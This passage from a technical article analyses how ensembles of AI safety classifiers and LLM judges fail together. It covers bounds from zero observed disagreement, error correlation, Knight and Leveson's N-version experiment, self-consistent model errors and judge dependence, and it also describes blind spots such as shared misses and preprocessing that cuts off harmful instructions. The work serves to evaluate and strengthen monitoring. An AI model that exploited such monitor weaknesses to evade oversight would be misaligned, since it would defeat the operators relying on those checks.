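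When the first vote is unanimous, ProbeGuard has no history of disagreement to examine, so it uses two other checks. The first extracts the main conclusion from each of the eight explanations and uses another model to estimate whether those conclusions support one another. The idea is that answers based on real knowledge should cite the same reason, while a shared misconception may come with eight different justifications.

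In the second check, the model writes search queries to find support for answers other than the consensus, the system retrieves documents, and all eight samples answer again with those documents in view. Across three benchmarks, the majority moved away from wrong unanimous answers in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and from correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%.

The difference comes mainly from the retrieved evidence. Telling the model to act as a devil's advocate without showing it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. Showing it irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

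Most wrong answers stayed the same when challenged, though, and correct answers are more common. At the rates above, challenging 100 wrong and 646 correct unanimous answers would change 14 to 27 of the wrong ones and 21 to 36 of the correct ones. A changed vote is therefore a reason to review an answer, but not to reverse it automatically.

The researchers combined the two checks into a score, which ranked a correct unanimous answer above a wrong one 68.5% of the time on MedQA, compared with 50% by chance. The model's probability for its own output did almost as well, at 68.0%, and adding it to the two checks raised the figure to 73.0%. An operator with access to these probabilities should probably try them before running the additional searches and answers. The counter-evidence check took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers.

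ProbeGuard also sets a threshold on the combined score so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate among the answers it accepts stays below a limit. With a limit of 15%, it accepted 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. But 13.4% of all unanimous answers were wrong, so accepting every one would also have met the limit in this test. With more calibration data, the method could certify a stricter limit of 10%. It then accepted 21.9% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those were wrong.

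The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions come from the same distribution as the questions the method is later used on. When the researchers pooled calibration data from two medical benchmarks, the method could not certify any answers. They tested only multiple-choice questions and three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

A safety ensemble could use a similar procedure by asking a prompted language model to explain a unanimous verdict and then looking for evidence against it, such as an exception in the written policy. A trained guard that returns only a label gives no explanation, so the operator would need another model to provide one. Nearly all traffic receives a unanimous "harmless" verdict, so the check is more practical for a small number of high-risk actions than for every such verdict.

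## What zero observed disagreement shows about independence

If the members of an ensemble give the same verdict on every item in a test, the operator can estimate an upper limit on how often they would disagree on similar traffic. The operator can infer much less about whether their errors are independent, although in some tests complete agreement is strong evidence that they are not.

### An upper limit on the disagreement rate

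If members disagree on a share *d* of items, the probability of seeing no disagreement in *n* independently drawn items is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *d* gives a 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The approximation is close even for small samples. With 20 observations, it gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%.

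*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with such injuries in as many as 4 of every 1,000 operations or 12 of every 100.

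For an ensemble that abstains on every split vote, the rule also limits the size of the review queue.

| Test items, all unanimous | Upper limit on disagreement | Expected split votes in 10,000 similar items, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test result, so the real queue may be much shorter, but an operator shouldn't plan for an empty one. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) describe the rule as a reminder that an event absent from *n* cases could plausibly occur three times in another *n*.

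A limit on the disagreement rate for all traffic can also hide disagreement on a rare class. In the running example, 1% of items are harmful, so 300 randomly drawn items would include about three harmful ones. If the overall disagreement rate were 1%, the classifiers could still disagree on every harmful item. To learn about harmful items, the operator has to apply the rule to them separately, and 30 harmful items with unanimous votes would only limit the disagreement rate for that class to about 10%.

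*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose traffic divides evenly among five topics, and the classifiers agree on all 100 test items for each. Each topic's limit is 3%, so the average is also 3%, but pooling all 500 items gives a limit of 0.6%.

### Templates and near-duplicates

The rule of three assumes that test items are drawn independently. Test sets often violate this because their developers fill a few templates with different words or ask a model to paraphrase a small number of prompts. If all members recognise one request for a stolen password, they will probably recognise nine rewordings of it, so the rewordings add little information.

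The usual correction divides the number of items by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of items in a cluster, such as the prompts from one template. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than other items and 1 if they all give the same result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a cluster whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as a single observation.

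Suppose 300 test items come from 30 templates with ten versions each. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 items are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the disagreement rate then rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the ICC is 1, the items are equivalent to 30 independent ones and the limit is about 10%.

Even a small ICC can matter in large clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. For nine pairs of language models with neighbouring ranks, the study calculated the difference between the two models' scores on each question. This difference is close to what an ensemble operator needs, since two classifiers choosing between the same two labels disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong.

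The median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, so clustering by subject nearly halved the effective number of questions. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to tell them apart from 432 to 13,621.

When a test has no split votes, its results can't be used to estimate the correction for clustering. Every item has the same value, zero disagreement, so there is no variation from which to estimate an ICC. The standard error is zero, with or without the adjustment for clusters, and the usual confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small evaluations. Among the methods it compared on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

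The operator therefore has to judge the overlap from how the developers made the items. The most cautious choice is to count each template once.

### Independent members, overlapping members and copies

To see what zero disagreement implies about independence, compare how likely it is under different assumptions. Suppose three members each err on a share *e* of the test items, whatever the true class. If their errors are independent, they are all right with probability (1 − *e*)³ and all wrong with probability *e*³. They split on the remaining items:

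Split rate for independent members = 1 − (1 − *e*)³ − *e*³ = 3*e*(1 − *e*)

Error correlation lowers this rate. Each two-to-one vote contains two pairs of members that disagree, so the split rate is half the sum of the three pairwise disagreement rates. If every pair has the same φ, this gives

Split rate = 3*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − φ)

Three identical copies of a classifier have φ = 1 and never split. The table shows the probability that a test of 50 independent items produces no split votes.

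| Error rate of each member | Split rate if independent | No split in 50 items, independent | No split in 50 items, φ = 0.6 | No split in 50 items, identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 47% | 74% | 100% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 5% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 1 in 7 million | 0.3% | 100% |

Zero disagreement is likely under all three assumptions when members err on one item in a thousand, so it barely helps to distinguish between the assumptions. If members err on one item in ten, independent members would almost certainly split at least once, so a test without split votes nearly rules out independence.

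In every row, zero disagreement is more likely when φ is higher, so it never favours independence over positive correlation, however many items the test contains. It counts only against negative correlation, in which members tend to make mistakes on different items and so disagree more often than independent members would.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same kind of reasoning to tests that find no harmful outputs. Kaur measures the evidence in a result by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. By this measure, the absence of an event is strong evidence only if one hypothesis made the event likely. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% change by a factor of only 1.3, while the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5%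 change by a factor of nearly 14.

By the same calculation, if three members have a known error rate of 10%, 8 unanimous items would favour identical copies over independence by ten to one. It would take 38 items at an error rate of 2% and 768 at 0.1%.

How far an operator should change their mind also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a configuration mistake loaded the same model three times and a 90% chance that the members are independent. If each member errs on 2% of items, 50 items without a split vote raise the probability of the mistake to about 70%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it rises only to about 11%.

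The relevant error rate is the one on the test items. The members in the running example wrongly flag 5% of harmless items and miss 20% of harmful ones, so if their errors were independent, they would split on 14% of harmless items and 48% of harmful ones. On a test with 25 items of each class, the chance of no split votes would be about 1 in 590 million. An operator who saw no split votes could conclude that the members' errors overlap heavily, or that the test items are much easier than the traffic that produced those error rates.

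Without labels, the operator can't separate these explanations. With correct labels, a few unanimous mistakes are enough to show that the members' errors aren't independent. Suppose three members agree on all 50 items and are all wrong on the same five, so each has an error rate of 10% on the test. If two members each made five errors at random, the chance that they would be wrong on the same five items is about 1 in 2.1 million.

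### When every verdict is correct

A test is most encouraging when all members agree and every verdict is right. Suppose three members classify 300 independent items without an error. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on each member's error rate, and the same bound on the joint error rate, the share of items on which all three are wrong.

The three limits can be multiplied to give a joint error rate of at most 0.01³, or one in a million, only if the members' errors are independent, and the test provides no evidence that they are. Three identical members with an error rate of 1% would classify all 300 items correctly about 5% of the time, and their joint error rate would be 1%, ten thousand times the multiplied limit.

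Assuming independence can produce an even smaller bound on the joint error rate. If all three members have the same error rate and err independently, the test contains 900 independent correct verdicts, which puts that rate below about 0.33%. Cubing this gives a joint error rate below about one in 27 million. The observations are the same, so the stronger claim comes entirely from assuming independence twice, first to pool the verdicts and then to multiply the error rates.

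A small amount of overlap is enough to make the product badly wrong. Prifti and colleagues model it with a "common shock". With probability ρ, the validators face a situation in which they share a blind spot and either all miss a defect or all catch it. Otherwise they miss it independently. If each has miss rate *p* and there are *K* of them, the probability that all miss is

ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ᴷ

With three validators, a miss rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the joint miss rate is about 0.1%. That is a thousand times the rate under independence, even though the validators err independently in nine tenths of cases. In this model, ρ equals the error correlation φ of each pair. Prifti and colleagues' simulations matched the formula, which confirms that their software implements the model. The simulations don't show whether the errors of real validators from different companies overlap in this way.

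Software engineers have faced the same problem since they began running several separately written programs in parallel. Three versions that each fail once in a hundred demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, and checking that one version fails no more than once in a hundred demands takes little testing. But *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports that evidence has shown that independence cannot be assumed. Engineers therefore have to measure how far the failures depend on each other, which the review describes as hard.

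Testing the whole system avoids the assumption that its members fail independently, but requires far more observations. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates.

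To show directly that an ensemble's joint error rate is below one in a million, an operator would need about three million independent items without a joint error. Running the classifiers on that many items may be affordable. But for a claim about the joint miss rate, every item would have to be harmful, and collecting three million distinct harmful items with reliable labels would be much harder.

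The limits for harmful and harmless items also differ unless the test has equal numbers of each. If only 30 of the 300 items are harmful, a perfect result puts each member's miss rate below about 10% and its false positive rate below about 1.1%. The 1% limit on the overall error rate then mostly reflects performance on harmless items.

### When φ and κ have no value

Some standard agreement statistics can be undefined when members never disagree. The formula for φ divides by *m* − *m*², where *m* is the miss rate. If neither member misses a harmful item, *m* is 0, and the formula becomes 0/0. The error consistency measure is undefined for the same reason. Without any errors to compare, there is no way to tell whether the members' errors would overlap.

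Cohen's κ measures agreement between verdicts rather than between errors:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two members agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags. If both members pass every item, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1, so κ is also 0/0. If they agree on every item and flag half of them, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 1.

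| Result for two members that always agree | κ | φ on harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts correct, test contains both classes | 1 | undefined |
| All verdicts correct, test contains only harmless items | undefined | no harmful items to measure |
| Both miss the same few harmful items and flag the rest | 1 | 1 |

A κ of 1 therefore doesn't show that errors overlap. Two excellent independent members and two copies of one member can both produce it.

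These statistics are also unstable when disagreement is very rare. If two members pass all 300 harmless items in a test, κ is undefined. If one of them instead flags a single item, they still agree on 99.7% of the items, but κ is 0, the value for agreement no better than chance. If each member flags one harmless item, φ for that class is 1 when they flag the same item and about −0.003 when they flag different ones.

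Analysis software can hide an undefined φ by replacing it with a default value. A default of 0 can look like evidence of independence, and a default of 1 like evidence of complete overlap. An operator should record the number of errors each member made alongside φ, so that readers can tell a measured value from a default.

Kaur explains why using another statistic can't fix the test. Relabelling or combining the same observations cannot add information about the hypotheses. If all the votes are unanimous and correct, every statistic calculated from them is based on that fact alone.

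### Why the test cannot compare disagreement policies

When a test produces no split votes, the any-flag, majority and unanimous-flag rules make identical decisions, and so does a policy that abstains on splits. All four therefore have the same false positive rate and miss rate on that test, and the abstaining policy has 100% coverage.

An operator could mistake zero observed disagreement for evidence that a conservative policy has no downside. In the running example, replacing the majority rule with an any-flag rule adds roughly 1,340 false positives and 10 catches. These all come from split votes, so a test without split votes cannot measure either number.

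The rule of three still limits how much the policies could differ. If the test has 150 harmless and 150 harmful items and all votes are unanimous, the upper limit on disagreement is about 2% for each class. On similar traffic with the running example's base rate, changing from the majority rule to the any-flag rule would then block at most about 198 more harmless items and catch at most about two more harmful ones, and both numbers could be zero. This is enough for an operator who only wants to know that the choice of policy affects few items, but it doesn't show which policy is better on those items.

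Rules that use scores can give different results even when all the members' flags agree. If three members return 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60 and flag anything above 0.5, all three flag the item. An averaging rule with a threshold of 0.58 allows it, because the average is 0.567. So a test without split votes can still compare averaging rules if the operator recorded the scores.

### Other reasons for unanimous votes

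Zero disagreement can also come from the test items or the software that runs the ensemble. The calculations above account only for the members' error rates and error correlation.

Independent classifiers can show no disagreement if the test has too few items or the items are too easy. If the classifiers are accurate, fifty items will often produce no split vote. A much larger test of blatant threats and soup recipes will often produce none either, because error rates on such items are close to zero. The rule of three then bounds the disagreement rate on easy items, which is little guide to the rate on ambiguous requests.

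A log may show several votes on an item that only one model judged. This can happen when two entries in a configuration file point to the same model under different names, when the system falls back to its main classifier because another is unavailable, or when a cache returns one member's earlier verdict in place of another's.

An ensemble method can be designed to run with one member. The linear-model versions of Li's conservative tool-selection policy have only one estimator, so their disagreement penalty is always zero and never contributes to a decision to abstain.

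Ensemble members can be different models and still agree because a shared preprocessing step damages their input. If that step cuts prompts off after the first 1,000 words, every member will miss a harmful instruction that comes later. A faulty translation step can have the same effect. In both cases, no member receives the evidence that might have led them to disagree.

Members can show zero disagreement because no score reaches their thresholds. If all members flag only scores above 0.9 and the highest score in the test is 0.7, they will all classify every item as harmless. On a test with labelled harmful items, this fault shows up as a 100% miss rate, but on unlabelled traffic it can look like good agreement about harmless content.

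All four policies behaved identically in Prifti and colleagues' early simulation runs because the original software wrongly counted warnings as approvals. A "blocker" overrides every policy, so the policies can differ only when some validators pass a task and others return a warning. Because of the error, a task with one "pass" and two "warn" verdicts had three approvals, which satisfied even the strictest policy.

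The researchers noticed the fault because they knew what the simulation should produce. At the lowest accuracy they tested, each validator was right half the time, so three independent validators should have disagreed on 75% of tasks, and at least some of the policies should have produced different results. When none did, the researchers examined the evaluator and corrected it. A team that expected its validators to agree might have taken the same output as a sign of reliability.

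The way software handles missing verdicts can distort the count of disagreements in either direction. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares judges that read the record of an AI agent's actions with judges that inspect the state those actions leave behind. It counts disagreements only on items where both judges returned a verdict. Without this restriction, the count for one of its datasets would have included 26 disagreements that did not exist. Conversely, if two members crash on the same item and the software records "safe" for both, it logs an agreement even though neither member returned a verdict.

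### Errors that one model repeats

An ensemble of repeated answers from one model is close to an ensemble of identical copies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how close, using language models to rate each response ten times in VerifyBench, a benchmark of answers to be marked right or wrong. The study calculated the correlation among the ratings separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that the difference between the two classes could not inflate it.

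Across 21 combinations of models and prompts, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula, ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The correlation did not appear to vary with the model's size, its family, or whether it reasoned before answering.

In the worst case, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took each model's most likely answer to each factual question, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

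The researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern continues in current systems.

Tan and colleagues then tested several methods for detecting wrong answers. The table shows the range of each method's AUROC across four models and two datasets. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

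| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning among sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first method is the closest to counting split votes. Among the methods without special training, it was the best at finding inconsistent errors, but it was no better than chance at finding self-consistent ones, because by definition those produce no variation. The probe did better because it uses the model's internal activations, though its accuracy also fell. For these results, the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

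Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, found a related problem in a model's successive answers to the same question. They interrupted the model's reasoning at regular intervals, asked for its current answer, and looked for the first point at which three consecutive answers agreed. On 500 mathematics problems, each attempted three times, the agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the answer the model gave after it finished reasoning.

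The researchers argue that repeated agreement shows only that an answer persists under the same questioning. When they asked for the answer in two wordings at the same point in the model's reasoning, the replies differed 54% of the time during the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% near the end. Repeating one wording would have hidden much of this uncertainty. Requiring longer agreement helped only up to a point, since the model still went on to abandon about 7% of the agreed answers.

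A different model can expose some of the errors that repeated runs of one model miss. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues passed one model's answers through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Using Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, instead raised it to 0.869, so much of the gain may come from the second model's size.

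The 9.6% figure does not show that the two models err independently. To test that, we would need to know how often Llama makes self-consistent errors on the other questions. If the rate there were 1%, the overlap would be far above chance. The questions also allowed many wrong answers, so two models could both be wrong without agreeing, which is impossible for classifiers with only two labels.

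## Testing members for independence and comparing policies

The operator needs labelled items that are hard enough to cause mistakes, and enough of them in each class, because a test without errors cannot show whether members' errors overlap. The test compares the observed rate of joint errors with the rate expected if the members' errors were independent.

### Choosing the items

Suppose two members each miss 2% of harmful items. If their errors are independent, both miss the same item 0.04% of the time, so an operator would need 25,000 harmful items to expect ten joint misses. If each missed 20%, 250 items would be enough. Strong dependence can be detected with fewer items. With a 2% miss rate and a correlation (φ) of 0.6 between the members' errors, 400 harmful items would produce about five joint misses, compared with the 0.16 expected under independence.

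Members make more errors on harder items, but the operator should choose the source of those items before seeing any verdicts. A test limited to items that at least one member got wrong leaves out every item that both got right. For example, two independent members that each miss 20% of harmful items produce at least one miss on 36% of them. Within that 36%, each member misses 56% of the items and both miss the same item 11% of the time, well below the 31% expected from multiplying their miss rates. The measured φ would be −0.8, even though their errors are independent across all harmful items.

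### A worked table

Suppose two members, A and B, classify 400 harmful items. A misses 80 of them and B misses 60, including 30 that both miss.

| | B misses | B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| A flags | 30 | 290 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The miss rates are 20% and 15%. If the errors were independent, both members would miss 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% of the items, or 12. Both missed the same 30, so the joint-error ratio (the observed count divided by the expected count) is 2.5.

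The formula for unequal miss rates gives φ:

φ = (0.075 − 0.03) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.045 / 0.143 = 0.32

A confidence interval for the ratio *r* is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of ln *r* is approximately

√(1/joint misses − 1/A's misses − 1/B's misses + (2*r* − 1)/items)

The standard error of ln *r* here is √(1/30 − 1/80 − 1/60 + 4/400) = 0.119. The 95% interval for ln *r* is 0.916 ± 1.96 × 0.119, which puts the ratio between 2.0 and 3.2. The usual large-sample interval for φ is 0.20 to 0.43. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap. Both intervals assume independently drawn items, so they are too narrow for a test that contains many rewordings of the same prompt.

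A test with the same proportions but only 40 items would have three joint misses, where independence predicts 1.2. Independent members with the same individual miss totals would produce three or more joint misses about 8% of the time, so the smaller test would not settle whether the members are independent.

Suppose the same members also classify 400 harmless items. A wrongly flags 20 and B wrongly flags 32, including four that A also flags. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be 1.6, so the ratio is again 2.5. But φ is only 0.10, because it depends on how common the errors are as well as on the ratio. The evidence against independence is also weaker, since independent members would produce four or more joint errors about 7% of the time.

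Combining the two classes would give 34 joint errors, compared with 11.5 expected under independence, a ratio of 3.0. This ratio is higher than in either class alone because both members err more often on harmful items than on harmless ones. Analysing the classes separately removes this effect and gives the operator the error counts needed to choose a disagreement policy. An any-flag rule misses the harmful items on which both members err, and a unanimous-flag rule wrongly flags the harmless items on which both err.

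### Easy and hard items

Differences in difficulty within a class can create correlation in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful items are easy and each member misses 5% of them, while the other 20 are hard and each member misses 80% of them. Assume the members' errors are independent within each difficulty level.

| | Items | One member misses | Both members miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
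| Hard | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 13 |

Each member misses 20% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives four expected joint misses, compared with the actual 13. The pooled φ is 0.56, close to the 0.61 that McDonnell and colleagues measured for ARAT's two classifiers.

The general formula treats each item as having its own probability of being missed, *p*₁ for one member and *p*₂ for the other:

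Joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The covariance is positive when items that are hard for one member tend to be hard for the other. If those items tend to be easy for the other member instead, the covariance is negative, and the two miss fewer items together than independent members would.

Correlation that comes only from item difficulty still matters, even though neither member influences the other, because an any-flag rule misses those 13 items whatever the cause. With three members of this kind, the rule would miss about 10 of 100 harmful items, compared with 0.8 in the running example. The pooled joint miss rate is therefore the right rate for predicting how a policy will perform on the same mix of items.

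The rates at each difficulty level can guide changes to the ensemble. If nearly all the joint misses come from hard items on which the errors are independent, another member that finds the same items hard will catch few of them, so a member that does better on hard items would help more. If members also miss the same easy items, they probably share a specific weakness that a different member might not have.

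The pooled φ also changes with the mix of easy and hard items. If 5% of harmful items were hard instead of 20%, φ would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 with the same two members. An operator should therefore report joint errors at each level of difficulty and weight them by the mix expected in traffic.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic test of independence comes from N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs in parallel and takes a vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

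Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program because a single set could have filtered out faults that several programs shared.

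The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. The reference program served the same purpose as labels do for a classifier. In two earlier experiments, researchers had treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, which could have hidden shared errors.

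The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To calculate how often several programs should fail together, Knight and Leveson used

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the individual failure rates under independence. The published rates imply about 127 such inputs in a million. The researchers observed 1,255, about ten times as many. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

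Some pairs overlapped far more than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3, so the joint-error ratio is about 1,070. Yet φ is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other inputs. When errors are rare, multiplying the two failure rates can therefore greatly underestimate joint failures even when φ is moderate.

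About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes.

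They concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that the result might or might not extend to other programs. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment, arguing that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and too little testing. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which researchers removed 82 faults from six programs before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

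Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted the wrong thing. A vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and two programs can do so because of different faults in unrelated parts of their code. According to the reply, the UCLA papers reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence.

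The reply also cites a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly. The study used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, with a development method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but they seem to be right on the statistical point, because a count of identical faults cannot show how often programs fail together.

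Voting reduced failures even though the hypothesis of independence was rejected. In the original experiment, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three versions failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the published failure counts, a majority of three independent versions would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, more than 600 times less often than a single version. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly 40.

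*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports Hatton's finding that using several versions of a program can make a system usefully more reliable even when their failures are not independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies of programs written by language models measured correctness and diversity, neither of which shows whether the programs fail independently.

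### Auditing language-model judges

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language models for dependence after allowing for question difficulty. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they defined a question's difficulty *d* as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They then fitted a curve for each model to estimate its probability of failing at each level of difficulty.

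If two models fail independently at a given difficulty, the probability that both fail is the product of their estimated probabilities, *p*₁*p*₂. The Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) measures how far joint failures exceed this product:

BEI = average of (1 − *d*)ʷ × (*Y* − *p*₁*p*₂)

Here *Y* is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise, and *w* sets how much extra weight easy questions receive. Suppose *w* is 1. If both models fail an easy question (*d* = 0.1) that each had a 5% chance of failing, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.0025) = 0.90. If both fail a hard question (*d* = 0.9) that each had a 90% chance of failing, it contributes only 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.019.

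Kuai and colleagues tested whether a pair's score could be due to chance by simulating independent failures with the same estimated probabilities and comparing the real score with the simulated ones. They also corrected for the number of pairs. Two Llama models had the highest score, 0.053. A Llama model and a Qwen model had the next highest, 0.040, so models from different companies can also share errors on easy questions.

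The index estimates difficulty from the failures of other models, so if nearly all models miss a certain kind of question, it rates those questions as hard and gives them little weight. For an ensemble, those shared misses may be the most dangerous ones. An operator could reduce the problem by having people rate the difficulty of the questions instead.

A second measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), examines whether two models that both fail a question choose the same wrong option. Some wrong options attract many models, so the researchers use the other models' wrong answers to estimate the probability *c* that two independent choices would match. Each question on which both models fail contributes

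−log(*c*) × (*Z* − *c*)

where *Z* is 1 if the two wrong answers match and 0 if they differ. A match therefore counts for more when it was less likely. With only two labels, *c* is always 1, so the measure is always zero. It could still be useful for guards that return a harm category or several levels of severity.

Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge answers from the others on new questions. A judge tended to approve more wrong answers from models that shared its errors. This tendency had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the BEI dependence score and 0.52 with the CIG score, compared with 0.06 for the plain correlation between the models' errors.

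On a separate set of mathematics problems, the correlation for BEI depended heavily on the weighting. It was 0.44 when *w* was 1, but between 0.18 and 0.28 for *w* from 2 to 5. A weak link between plain error correlation and biased judging doesn't make φ less useful for a disagreement policy, because φ directly determines the joint miss rate.

### What reweighting adds

Kuai and colleagues also used the scores to combine the three judges' verdicts. Each judge's weight rises with its accuracy and falls with its dependence on the other judges and on the model whose answer it is judging. The researchers set the weights using 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

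| Method | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weights that reflect accuracy only | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights that reflect accuracy and dependence | 88.2% | 89.6% |

The full method improves accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over majority voting, but weighting by accuracy alone provides 3.4 of those points. Allowing for dependence adds only 0.1 points of accuracy and 0.5 points of precision, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

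Changing the weights also has little effect when there are three judges and two possible verdicts. Suppose the system accepts an answer when the approving judges hold more than half of the total weight. If no judge holds more than half, any two judges outweigh the third, as in a majority vote. If one judge holds more than half, that judge decides alone. Reweighting can therefore change a verdict only by letting one judge overrule the other two, and an operator should check whether that judge would do as well without them. Finer adjustments are possible with larger ensembles or with judges that return scores.

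### Building disagreement in

An operator can try to choose members that make different errors instead of correcting for dependence afterwards. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes an ensemble designed this way for a competition on harmful German tweets. The competition's four tasks were to find calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violent content and criminal defamation.

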